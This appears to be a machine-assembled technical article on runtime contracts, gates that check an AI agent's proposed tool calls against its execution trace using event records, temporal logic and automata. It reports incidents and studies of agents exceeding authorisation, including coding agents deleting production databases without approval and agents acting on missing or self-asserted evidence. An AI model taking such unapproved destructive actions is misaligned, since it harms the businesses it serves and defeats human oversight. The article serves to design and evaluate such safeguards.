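# Runtime contracts that check an AI agent's tool calls against its execution trace

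## Why the order of an agent's tool calls matters

A runtime contract for an AI agent is a machine-checkable rule about which actions the agent may take, given what has already happened in the same run. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses a tool call and reads the result until the task ends. A tool call is a structured request to run an external function with given arguments, such as looking up an order or sending an email. Some calls are safe only if other steps came first. For example, a shop may want its agent to issue a refund only after the agent has checked the return policy and the customer has agreed. A component outside the model, called the gate, can test proposed calls against the contracts and block any that break them before they take effect.

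### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, sends it the task, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model then either answers the user or proposes a tool call. The harness dispatches a proposed call by releasing it to the tool, and from then on the call can have effects. The harness adds the tool's result to the conversation, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. The steps the agent takes make up its trajectory, and the trace is the record of those steps that a checker reads.

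A gate should check each tool call after the agent proposes it and before it is dispatched, while the order, inbox or database is still untouched. A checker that runs after dispatch can detect a violation and raise an alarm, but it cannot prevent one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls these the prospective and retrospective modes. Some organisations can use only the retrospective mode, because they rent an agent from a third party that exposes its logs but offers no way to intercept calls.

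*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes a very simple gate for a personal assistant that keeps a food log, a spending log and a wiki. The harness assumes that a tool can write unless its description marks it as read-only. When the model proposes a write, the harness holds the call and shows the user a confirmation box. The call runs only if the user approves it within ten minutes, and a token ensures that the arguments match the approved ones byte for byte. Every write therefore has the same prerequisite, the user's approval. Contracts also allow prerequisites that differ from tool to tool and depend on earlier steps of the run.

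### One refund call in two runs

Suppose a retail agent has four tools. `get_order_details` returns what the customer bought and how much they paid, and `check_return_policy` returns whether the shop takes the item back. `request_confirmation` asks the customer to approve a proposed refund and returns yes or no, and `issue_refund` pays the refund. A customer writes that the kettle from order 1042 leaks. Two runs might go as follows.

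| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order_details(1042)` returns: kettle, $40, delivered | `get_order_details(1042)` returns: kettle, $40, delivered |
| 2 | `check_return_policy(1042, kettle)` returns: eligible | `issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)` |
| 3 | `request_confirmation(1042, kettle, $40)` returns: yes | |
| 4 | `issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)` | |

The refund call is identical in both runs. Run A is acceptable. In run B, the agent never checked whether the kettle qualifies, and the customer, who may have wanted a replacement, never agreed to a refund. Run B could still turn out well if the kettle happens to qualify and the customer is happy with the money. The shop still has reason to forbid it, because an agent that skips the check will eventually refund something the shop does not take back.

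Most business software already has two kinds of check that could apply here. Argument validation compares the call with a schema and with stored data to confirm that the order exists, the amount does not exceed the price, and the payment method belongs to the customer. Role-based permissions determine whether the agent may use the tool at all. Both checks depend only on the agent's identity, the call and perhaps the order record, which are all the same in run A and run B, so each check must give the same result in both runs. An administrator can therefore only allow both refunds or block both, and blocking both means that the agent can never issue a refund.

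One reply is that the shop should build the check into the refund tool, so that `issue_refund` looks for an approval in the database before it pays. That works for any fact that the database holds, and a gate can query such facts as well. But a customer's "yes" in a chat window often leaves no row in a database, and neither does the fact that the agent read a confidential file ten steps earlier. For these the trace may be the only evidence. (What exactly the trace has to contain before a prerequisite counts as met is a harder matter than the table suggests.)

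The same structure appears in two examples outside retail, neither of which requires an attacker. In the first, from Kaptein and colleagues, an agent reads from a database and then emails someone outside the company. It has permission for both steps, and only the combination could leak data. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling agent in a 5G network that gradually takes capacity away from the public-safety service. Each reallocation passes its local check, but together they make the network miss a mandated recovery window.

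### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues put the difference between these checks into a formula. They write the path of a run as a sequence of steps, where each step has a type, an input and an output. A policy is then a function

π(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

in which A is the agent, Pᵢ is the path up to step i, s\* is the proposed next action and Σ is a state that all agents in the organisation share. The action s\* has a type and an input but no output yet, because it has not run. The result is the probability that executing s\* would violate the policy. Σ matters when the relevant fact lies outside the agent's own path: in the retail case, a second agent might already have refunded the same order.

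Access control is a special case that ignores the path, the arguments and the shared state. It returns 0 if the type of s\* is on the list of actions that A may take, and 1 otherwise. Argument validation also checks the input of s\*, but still ignores the path. A simple contract for the refund example uses the path. It returns 0 if Pᵢ contains a policy check with the result "eligible" and a confirmation with the result "yes", both for this order and this item, and 1 otherwise. It therefore returns 0 for the refund in run A and 1 for the refund in run B.

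Not every policy has to be a yes-or-no rule. One of the examples in the paper scores an outgoing email by the most sensitive data that the agent has read so far, so that an agent which has read material at level 3 of 5 gets a score of 0.6. To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues compute

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

and read v as the probability that the action violates at least one of them. Two policies with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. That reading is correct only if the violations are statistically independent, which policies about the same email may well not be. For contracts that return only 0 or 1 the problem disappears, because a single 1 makes v equal to 1.

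Kaptein and colleagues also require each policy to be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every decision. A gate can keep a few running values, such as whether an approval has occurred, how sensitive the data has been and how many steps have passed, and update them at each step instead of rereading the whole path. The paper's formula shows what kind of information a check needs, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well any particular gate works.

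### Why a prompt does not enforce the order

An instruction in the prompt never to issue a refund before the customer confirms is part of the model's input, so it changes how likely the different paths are. It cannot block the forbidden call if the model proposes it anyway, so it is not a policy in the scheme above. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

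The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often an agent oversteps, which is a good reason to write prompts well. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which an agent did something the request did not authorise. They ran each scenario with two prompts that were identical except for a block of text that spelled out the scope of the user's consent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 0.0% of the paired runs with that block and 17.1% without it. But the zero is a frequency in a sample, under one wording, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within scope on the next run.

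The software around the model also mattered. In the same study, OpenHands, a framework that asks before it continues, had rates between 0.2% and 4.5%, while three less restrictive products had rates between 5.4% and 27.7%. The products also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to asking alone.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when natural-language instructions are the only limit. Its sandbox deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible in each of 286 tasks. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and even the best combination of model and harness did so in 10.5% of its runs. More reasoning effort hardly changed the overall rate (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low). These two studies count actions outside the agent's scope, a broader category than actions in the wrong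 order, so their percentages do not apply directly to refunds. They do show that current agents still commit some violations when only instructions restrain them.

### A deletion without a confirmation

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It then deleted a storage volume that held the production data and backups at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. The deletion took about nine seconds and, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*,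 a single call. Nobody had asked for it, and no step required a human to confirm it. Railway later restored the data.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that the agent held a token with full permissions and had called an old endpoint that lacked the company's usual delay on deletions. Access control worked as configured, since the token allowed the call. A contract could have required a recorded human confirmation for each volume before the agent deleted it.

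Lambert writes that a control like the one in his assistant would have stopped the database deletion. That is plausible, but nobody has rerun the incident with a gate with such a contract in place. The claim also assumes that the agent could reach Railway only through the gate.

### Where the word "contract" comes from

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed reasoning about programs with statements of the form P {Q} R, which means that if precondition P holds before program Q starts, condition R holds when Q finishes. Bertrand Meyer later turned this into design by contract, a method for building software in which each routine has a precondition and a postcondition. In an interview, Artima's *Design by Contract*, Meyer describes the precondition as a duty of the caller and a benefit to the routine, which then has fewer cases to handle. For example, a routine that computes square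 roots may require a non-negative number. *Design by Contract*, a Trinity College Dublin course page on Meyer's textbook, uses this example to argue that the caller should meet the condition instead of the routine testing its input anyway, which is called "defensive programming".

That division of labour makes sense when the caller is ordinary code. If a call violates its precondition, the calling program has a bug, and a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it permanently. A language model has no faulty line to fix, and it may meet the condition in ninety-nine runs and fail in the next. Its instructions are prompts, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that prompts have no formal semantics and no enforcement mechanism. The gate, which is separate from the caller, therefore has to check the condition every time. This is the defensive programming that the course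 page rejects, but done in a separate component.

The square-root routine's precondition depends only on its input, whereas the refund contract depends on what happened earlier in the run. A refusal also goes back into the conversation instead of ending in an error report for a programmer, and the model may respond with the missing step or with another call that nobody anticipated. Bhardwaj accounts for this uncertainty by defining a contract as satisfied if the agent complies with at least a given probability, keeps its deviations within a tolerance and recovers within a set number of steps. A gate that must never release an unconfirmed refund needs a stricter, deterministic contract.

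### The customer-service tests

Several trials of gates use τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, two simulated customer-service tests from the company Sierra. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see, and the agent has database tools and a written policy to follow. The tools enforce only a few of the policy's rules; for example, they return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile. After the run, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for required facts. The run scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can score 1 even if the agent issued a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids; run B above could pass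 in this way. They also introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. An agent that solves a task in 6 of 8 trials has an estimated pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^4 of about 0.21. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a phone's airplane-mode switch, so the agent has to guide the customer through part of the repair. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a model-training paper that uses the benchmark, a later release of τ²-bench contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks, so scores from before and after that release are not strictly comparable.

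## What the trace must show before a prerequisite counts as met

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a retail run in which the gate blocks a refund even though the agent checked the return policy first. The agent calls `get_order_details` and then `check_return_policy` for order 4821, and both calls pass. It then proposes `issue_refund` for the same order with the amount 127. At this point the gate holds three facts: the user has authenticated, the order exists, and the return status is "not_shipped", meaning the customer has not sent the item back. The refund contract requires the status "received", so the gate blocks the call. The agent instead calls `request_return_confirmation` to find out whether the return has arrived.

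A contract that only required `check_return_policy` to run before `issue_refund` would have allowed this refund. The check ran first and was for the right order, but it could not show that the item had been returned. A contract therefore has to specify the required fact as well as the call that usually supplies it, and the trace has to include enough detail for the gate to check that fact.

### The event record

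The gate reads the trace as a list of events, one per step. The table shows the fields a usable record needs, with examples from the kettle refund in order 1042.

| Field | Example | Rules that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | support agent, acting for customer 77 | who may act, and for whom |
| Tool | `check_return_policy` | any rule about the order of calls |
| Arguments | order 1042, kettle | two calls must concern the same thing; limits on amounts |
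| Status | succeeded, failed or unknown | an earlier step must have worked; a step may happen only once |
| Result | "eligible" | the answer matters, not only the call |
| Time | step 2, 14:03 | ordering and expiry |
| Source | the shop's policy service | which evidence counts |
| Link to earlier events | the confirmation that this refund uses up | single use; what influenced a call |

Published formats organize this information differently. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines an event as a type, a timestamp, a payload and a hash that links it to the previous event, which helps reveal tampering. The payload holds the tool, arguments and result.

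Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose a fuller format called Message-Action Traces for systems in which several agents work together. Each record holds the step number, the acting agent and its role, a summary of the system's state, the action, and the resulting observation. It also holds links between items, for example that a tool result "supports" a claim. Finally, it lists the contracts checked at that step, which ones failed, how serious the failure was, and what the system did about it. An engineer can then find the first step that broke a rule and replay the run from the record. The paper defines the format and a set of metrics but reports no experiments.

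Detailed records also store a lot of private data. Paduraru and colleagues suggest keeping only what the checks require, such as identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters. How much can be hashed or redacted depends on what the contracts check. A hash of an order number is enough to test whether two calls concern the same order, but a hash of an amount can't show whether the amount is below $50.

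### Success and matching arguments

Suppose the refund contract requires an earlier policy check. The following trace contains one, and the gate should still block the refund:

```
check_return_policy(1042, kettle)  -> error: service unavailable
issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)
```

Because the call failed, the trace doesn't show whether the kettle qualifies. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a defence against instructions hidden in tool results. The defence adds a call to its evidence history only if the gate allowed the call and the call then succeeded. The agent's stated plans and its restatements of earlier text do not count as evidence. The contract must also check the result, because a call can succeed and return "not eligible".

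Agents sometimes act after a lookup returns nothing. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) built SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 tasks that scores whether an agent had the required evidence before it acted. In one experiment, they made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action tasks. The three agent configurations they tested still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have returned the missing record. If those calls came before the action, a contract that matched only the tool's name would have counted the prerequisite as met.

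The earlier call must also concern the same order and the same customer:

```
check_return_policy(1038, toaster)  -> eligible
issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)
```

In an example from Lin and colleagues, reading the amount of charge C1 does not support a refund of charge C2, even if both amounts are $49.99. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate whose rules can refer only to events that share a user, a conversation or a resource, so the last reading of one order can't be confused with the last reading of another. In tests of five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the gate stopped 1,702 calls, 268 of which concerned something the customer did not own.

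### Freshness and revocation

A fact can be true when the agent reads it and false when the agent acts on it:

```
Monday  get_order_details(1042)  -> delivered, not refunded
Friday  issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)
```

A colleague or another agent may have refunded the kettle on Wednesday. The usual remedy is an expiry rule. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) defines a piece of evidence τ as fresh at time t if

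0 ≤ t − Time(τ) ≤ Δ

where Time(τ) is the moment of issue and Δ is the length of the window. The left-hand inequality rejects evidence with a date in the future.

Clock time is only one way to measure the age of evidence. One contract template from Paduraru and colleagues counts steps instead, requiring a verification within the last h steps before any external call with side effects. Sample code in *HASTE* (2026), a paper on adapting harnesses to new attacks, discards all evidence from before the latest user message. *PACE* (2026) ties each authorisation to a particular version of the system's state and rejects the authorisation if the state has since changed.

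Each choice has a drawback. A time window is easy to implement, but an order can change one second after the agent reads it. Discarding evidence at each user message guards against acting on an old request. In the kettle example, though, if the customer's "yes" arrives as a chat message, it discards the policy check that came just before it, and the agent has to repeat the check. State versions detect the change itself, but only if the version covers everything the decision depends on. If it covers much more than that, unrelated changes will invalidate good evidence.

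Approvals can also end before they expire, because someone withdraws them:

```
request_confirmation(1042, kettle, $40)  -> yes
revoke_confirmation(1042, kettle)
issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)
```

The revocation is visible in this trace, but it may not be if the withdrawal happens in another system. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for long tasks, includes a case of this kind. An agent may share a confidential file outside the company only with an active approval, but the user's request still refers to one from earlier in the run that is no longer valid. To judge the call, a checker must check whether the approval in the trace is still active when the file is shared.

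### Single use

A confirmation for one refund should not pay for two:

```
request_confirmation(1042, kettle, $40)  -> yes
issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)          -> success
issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)
```

The gate has to record which confirmations the agent has already used, since the second refund may follow within seconds, before an expiry rule would block it. Many systems do this by issuing a single-use token for each approval, but *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows why that can fail. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the agent never receives the acknowledgement, so it requests the transfer again. A system that records only that the first token was used may issue a second token for the same approval, and the user pays $1,000.

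This can happen without an attacker. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome of each action uncertain in one of four ways. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58.0% when the acknowledgement was lost and 46.0% after a timeout.

The paper's remedy is to count uses per approval instead of per token. The system stores one lasting record for each combination of action and confirmation, including the number of uses the user allowed, and any new token points back to that record. The system must therefore recognise when two differently written calls would have the same effect. In a test with 648 pairs of calls, conversion rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%, without treating any two different actions as the same.

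When a tool call's outcome is uncertain, it is also unclear when the call counts as a use. In LeanGuard, the gate from Sankar and colleagues, the journal records a reservation before the tool runs and afterwards adds the outcome as success, failure or unknown. An unknown outcome keeps the reservation in place, so the agent can't simply retry. This prevents a double refund, but if the first attempt failed, the customer gets nothing until someone resolves it. Xu and colleagues instead repeat the call with the same identifying key, so the payment service can recognise the repeat and return the earlier result. This is safe only if the service honours such keys.

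### Hard and soft evidence

In the last kind of failing trace, the agent itself wrote the evidence:

```
agent message: "The kettle is eligible under the return policy."
issue_refund(1042, kettle, $40)
```

A requirement is met only if the trace contains hard evidence that satisfies it. Ng and colleagues call an event hard evidence for a property if some verifier can accept or reject the property based on that event. They define a verifier as a deterministic procedure that runs in polynomial time and takes as input the event, the property and some external reference, such as a database, but never the agent's internal state. Any other event is soft evidence, because its value depends on whether the model's text is correct. A failed test run is hard evidence because it settles whether the code passes, but it doesn't meet the requirement that the code pass.

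The model's statement that it checked the policy is soft evidence because the model can produce the same sentence whether or not it made the check. If a gate searches the trace and finds a matching call to `check_return_policy`, the call is the evidence and the gate doesn't need the statement. The model's written reasoning is soft for the same reason. Ng and colleagues mainly use the distinction to decide when a harness should accept a task as finished, but it applies unchanged to preconditions.

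*PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses a second model to verify proposed calls, describes two cases in which the verifier accepted the agent's own claims as evidence. In one airline task, the agent claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The verifier approved the call, but the booking system responded that the balance was too low. In another task, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a flight existed on the requested date, but the system could not find it. Neither call did any damage because the tools rejected both, but a tool without those internal checks might have executed such a call.

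Customer consent is harder to classify. If the customer presses a button on a screen that shows the order and the amount, a program can compare the stored record with the proposed call. LeanGuard ties a confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource, the version of the state and the details the customer saw. A typed "sure, go ahead" needs interpretation, and Sankar and colleagues' proofs about their gate do not cover that step. In their experiments, a separate model call stood in for the confirmation screen, and their audit found that it had wrongly produced some confirmations. Interpretation can also be too strict. One version of the PolicyGuard verifier required particular wording, so it rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" and falsely blocked the call.

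### Facts that only the database holds

A trace contains what the agent looked up and what happened in its own run. It doesn't contain the parcel that the warehouse scanned a minute ago. For order 4821, the latest event in the trace might still give the return status as "not_shipped" after the item has arrived, and the gate would then block a refund that the customer is owed. The error could also go the other way, as with the kettle that someone else refunded on Wednesday. For facts that people or programs outside the run can change, the gate should query the live system when the agent proposes the call. (The state can change again between the check and the execution, which is a problem for the enforcement layer.)

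For every proposed call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the relevant backend data and evaluates the contract against the snapshot and the journal of earlier events. If a field is missing or malformed, the gate refuses the call instead of treating the condition as false. This matters for rules with a "not" in them. For example, if a rule allows a refund when the order is *not* already refunded, treating a missing refund field as false would let the refund through.

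A live query is most valuable when the tool makes few checks of its own. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) contrasts two cancellation tools. The retail tool returns an error if the order is no longer pending, so a gate that tests the same condition is redundant. The airline tool may check only that the reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the fare class, the timing, the insurance or an already flown segment rules out cancellation. The call then succeeds without an error and leaves the database wrong. To prevent this, the gate needs those facts about the reservation before dispatch.

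If the gate can look up eligibility itself, a live query may well be enough to keep the refund safe, even if the agent never checked. Lin and colleagues are stricter and consider a refund unsupported if the agent had not established the facts beforehand, even when the rules permit the refund and it succeeds. There is some reason for this, since the agent also uses what it has read to choose amounts and advise the customer. But the stricter rule would interrupt many runs that end well. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined successful calls that changed data in a standard agent's runs, counting only runs that passed their final test. At least one required earlier read was missing for 25.4% of these calls in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks. A gate that required the reads would have stopped those calls, at least until the agent made the missing reads.

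### Reducing the trace to a small state

A long run can have thousands of events, so a gate may work from a few running values instead of the full trace. A flag records whether something has happened, a counter records how often, and a latched value keeps the highest level reached so far. Kaptein and colleagues call these values a sufficient statistic for a policy, meaning that the policy gives the same result from them as from the full trace.

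A gate may need little state. The one in HASTE's sample code keeps only a counter of read-only calls and a list of the names, amounts and permissions those calls returned. A new user message resets both. If the counter is at zero, the gate blocks any call with side effects. Otherwise it checks the list for evidence that matches the call's critical arguments, and flags the call if there is none. The list is needed because the counter alone would accept any earlier read, even an unrelated one.

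State that is sufficient for one contract can be too coarse for another. Suppose the gate keeps a single flag, `policy_checked`, for the whole run. The agent checks the policy for the toaster, the flag becomes true, and the refund for the kettle passes. The gate needs a separate flag for each order and item. A counter has a similar weakness. Two confirmations and one refund leave one confirmation unused, but the count doesn't identify which order it belongs to. A latched value never reverts, which is right for "the agent has read confidential data" but wrong for "the customer has approved", because the customer may withdraw the approval.

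The small state also depends on which contracts existed when the run began. If the shop adds a rule halfway through a long run, the gate may already have discarded details the new rule needs. Storing the full trace as well is therefore sensible, even if the gate rarely reads it.

### One run, two traces

So far, each run has had one correct trace. Barke and Murali give an example of a run with two correct traces, one that passes the contract and one that fails it. The contract forbids acquiring a resource twice without a release in between. A parent agent acquires a resource r, such as a file that only one agent at a time may edit, and then delegates some of the work on r to a sub-agent. The logging software could record the parent's release of r either when the parent delegates the work or after the sub-agent has finished. If the log also records the sub-agent as acquiring r, the two traces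 are as follows.

| Event | Release logged at delegation | Release logged at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `acquire(parent, r)` | `acquire(parent, r)` |
| 2 | `release(parent, r)` | `acquire(sub, r)` |
| 3 | `acquire(sub, r)` | `release(sub, r)` |
| 4 | `release(sub, r)` | `release(parent, r)` |
| Verdict | allowed | violation at event 2 |

The agents took the same actions in both cases. Neither trace contains an obviously false entry, because "release" has no precise meaning when one agent hands its work to another.

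Refunds can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose a contract allows one refund per order, and the agent retries a call to `issue_refund` that timed out. The second attempt breaks the contract if the log records a refund when the harness dispatches the call, but not if it records one only when the payment service reports success. LeanGuard's reservations in effect count the refund at dispatch.

Barke and Murali conclude that the procedure that turns a run into a trace should be carefully defined as a formal object in its own right. In practice, whoever writes a contract also has to specify which occurrence in the real system creates each event the contract mentions. For the shared file, the file system could log when it grants or removes an agent's lock, so the logging software would no longer have to infer it.

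## Ordering rules in temporal logic and the state machines that check them

Once every event in a trace has a defined meaning, a contract can specify which events must come before others. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules, and a standard construction turns each rule into a state machine that a gate can run alongside the agent. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) used this approach in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* to build ContrAgent, a gate that checks each tool call before the tool runs and can also score the trace of a finished run. The check uses no language model, so the same trace always produces the same verdict.

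### Temporal logic on finite traces

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a way to reason about programs. LTL describes infinite sequences, but an agent's run ends, so ContrAgent uses LTLf, a version for finite traces. LTLf can also be checked with simpler automata. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) explains that monitors for ordinary LTL usually treat a run in progress as the start of an infinite one, which requires a more complicated kind of automaton.

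Rules are built from tests that are true or false at a given step. `Call(issue_refund)` is true at a step where the agent calls the refund tool. Other tests compare an argument with a limit, check a tool's result for a pattern, or compare a running count with a bound. The usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine these tests, and four temporal operators relate one step to later steps.

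| Operator | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | there is a next step, and p is true there |
| F p ("eventually") | p is true at this step or some later one |
| G p ("always") | p is true at this step and every later one |
| p U q ("until") | q is true at this step or some later one, and p is true at every step before that |

In ContrAgent, each step is one agent action, so "next" means the agent's next action, not the return of the current tool call.

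At the last step of a run, X p is false for any p, because there is no next step. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a weak "next", written here as Xw, which is true at the last step. Suppose a rule says "after a refund, the next action is a confirmation", and the run stops right after the refund. The run breaks the rule if it is written with X, but satisfies it if it is written with Xw.

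### The refund rule as a formula

Let `refund` stand for a call to `issue_refund` and `check` for a call to `check_return_policy`. Xiao and colleagues express "refund only after a policy check" as

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The left half is true if the agent checks the policy at some point and issues no refund before then. Because U requires the check to happen, the left half is false if a customer only asks about opening hours and the agent never checks the policy, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The right half covers such runs, because it is true whenever the agent never issues a refund.

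With this formula, one check permits any number of later refunds. A shop that wants a new check for each refund could add

G(refund → Xw((¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund))

which applies the original rule again from the step after each refund. The weak "next" is necessary because the refund may be the last step of the run.

The shop can require the right result as well as the call by replacing `check` with a test that `check_return_policy` returned "eligible". ContrAgent evaluates this test when the tool returns and adds the test's result to the record of the call, without counting it as another step.

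Making the formula distinguish one customer order from another is harder. ContrAgent has a test that compares a tool call's argument with a stored value, such as the customer's account. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) instead allows variables in rules. Its checker collects the possible values from the trace, such as all order numbers, and tests a copy of the rule for each. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using metric first-order temporal logic, which has built-in variables for data, with MonPoly, an existing monitor for that logic.

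### Building the automaton

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. A DFA has a fixed set of states and moves to exactly one next state for each input. The DFA for the refund rule only has to track whether the agent has checked the policy and whether it has already broken the rule, so three states are enough: Unchecked (where every run starts), Checked, and Violated.

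In an example from Xiao and colleagues, an agent has obtained an approval and then proposes a $50 refund, although the limit is $42. The formula G(refund → amount ≤ 42) expresses this limit. Adding this formula to the refund rule gives the following automaton.

| Current state | Policy check | Refund of $42 or less | Refund above $42 | Any other call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Checked | Violated | Violated | Unchecked |
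| Checked | Checked | Checked | Violated | Checked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The gate compares the refund amount with the limit and passes only the result to the automaton. The automaton's state doesn't include the amount, so the automaton stays small even though a refund could be for any amount.

Here are three short traces.

| Calls | States after each call | Result |
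|---|---|---|
| order details, policy check, refund of $40 | Unchecked, Checked, Checked | the gate allows all three |
| order details, refund of $40 | Unchecked, Violated | the gate blocks the refund |
| order details, policy check, refund of $50 | Unchecked, Checked, Violated | the gate blocks the refund |

When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from the monitored trace and returns the automaton to its previous state. In the second trace, the automaton goes back to Unchecked, and the agent can check the policy and propose the refund again. Without this rollback, the automaton would stay in Violated, and the gate would have to block everything else in the run.

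### Assumptions, guarantees and the blocking rule

A ContrAgent contract consists of two formulas, an assumption about what the agent's environment must provide and a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. The environment includes tool results, user input, permissions and other agents. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service fails, the contract's report attributes the failure to the environment rather than the agent.

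To evaluate a contract during a run, the gate has to account for how the run might continue. Winkler and colleagues distinguish four cases, since the trace so far may satisfy or violate a formula, and either verdict may be permanent or may still change. The gate can identify the case by checking which states the automaton can still reach. In the example above, Unchecked and Checked satisfy the rule for now, since an excessive refund could still break it. Violated is permanent because no path leads out of it.

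ContrAgent combines the verdicts on the two formulas into one of three values.

| Value | Condition |
|---|---|
| IDLE | no way of finishing the run satisfies the assumption |
| FAIL | some way of finishing the run satisfies the assumption, but none satisfies the guarantee |
| ACTIVE | any other case |

The gate allows an event if every contract stays ACTIVE, and blocks the first event that would change any contract to FAIL or IDLE. It therefore also reacts to broken assumptions. If a tool result breaks an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the agent, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

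The gate must block only permanent violations, because some violations are temporary. Under the rule "confirm after each refund", every refund leaves the rule unmet until the agent sends the confirmation, so a gate that blocked temporary violations would never allow a refund.

### Checking one step at a time

For each formula, ContrAgent keeps a residual, the part that the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and rewrites it after each step instead of building the full automaton in advance. This method, called progression, relies on the fact that p U q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p U q is true from the next step on. G p is true now if p is true now and G p is true from the next step on. The gate fills in the values for the current step and simplifies the resulting formula.

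For the refund rule without the limit, the residuals are as follows.

| Call | Residual afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start of the run) | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund |
| `get_order_details` | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund |
| then `check_return_policy` | true |
| or instead `issue_refund` | false |

Looking up the order does not affect the rule. The policy check makes the left half true, so no later step can break the rule. A refund without a prior check makes both halves false, so the gate blocks it.

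Xiao and colleagues state that the time a check takes depends on the contracts and the tests in them but not on the length of the trace, because the gate never rereads earlier events. This holds only if the gate simplifies the residuals well. Winkler and colleagues note that one rewriting step can double the size of a formula, so the residual could in principle grow exponentially during a run. With suitable simplifications, each formula has only finitely many different residuals, and they repeat. In ContrAgent's customer-service tests, with 38 to 65 contracts in use, the median check took 0.097 milliseconds on a laptop.

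Building the automaton in advance makes each later step faster, but the construction can take a very long time for large formulas. Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,637 pairs of formulas and traces from business-process logs, with a limit of three minutes per pair. Progression finished 3,535 pairs, while the automaton method finished 2,621. The automaton method was about twice as fast on the pairs that both finished. Either method is adequate for a rule as short as the refund rule.

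Progression can be slow to notice that a run can no longer succeed. Suppose a contract requires the agent to confirm every refund and forbids confirmations after the agent has closed the ticket:

G(refund → F confirm) ∧ G(close → G ¬confirm)

The agent issues a refund and then proposes to close the ticket without having sent a confirmation. If it closes the ticket, the residual will contain both F confirm and G ¬confirm. No continuation can satisfy both, but neither is false by itself, so a gate that only simplifies formulas may allow the call. Sending a confirmation later would then violate G ¬confirm, and ending the run without one would violate F confirm.

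A satisfiability test would catch the problem in time because it determines whether any continuation satisfies the residual. The gate could then block the closing of the ticket until the agent has confirmed the refund. Winkler and colleagues run such a test at every step where it is needed, and it took 62% of their monitor's time on average. ContrAgent reports a violation only when the residual simplifies to false, so its reports are correct but can come late.

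### What a gate can enforce by blocking

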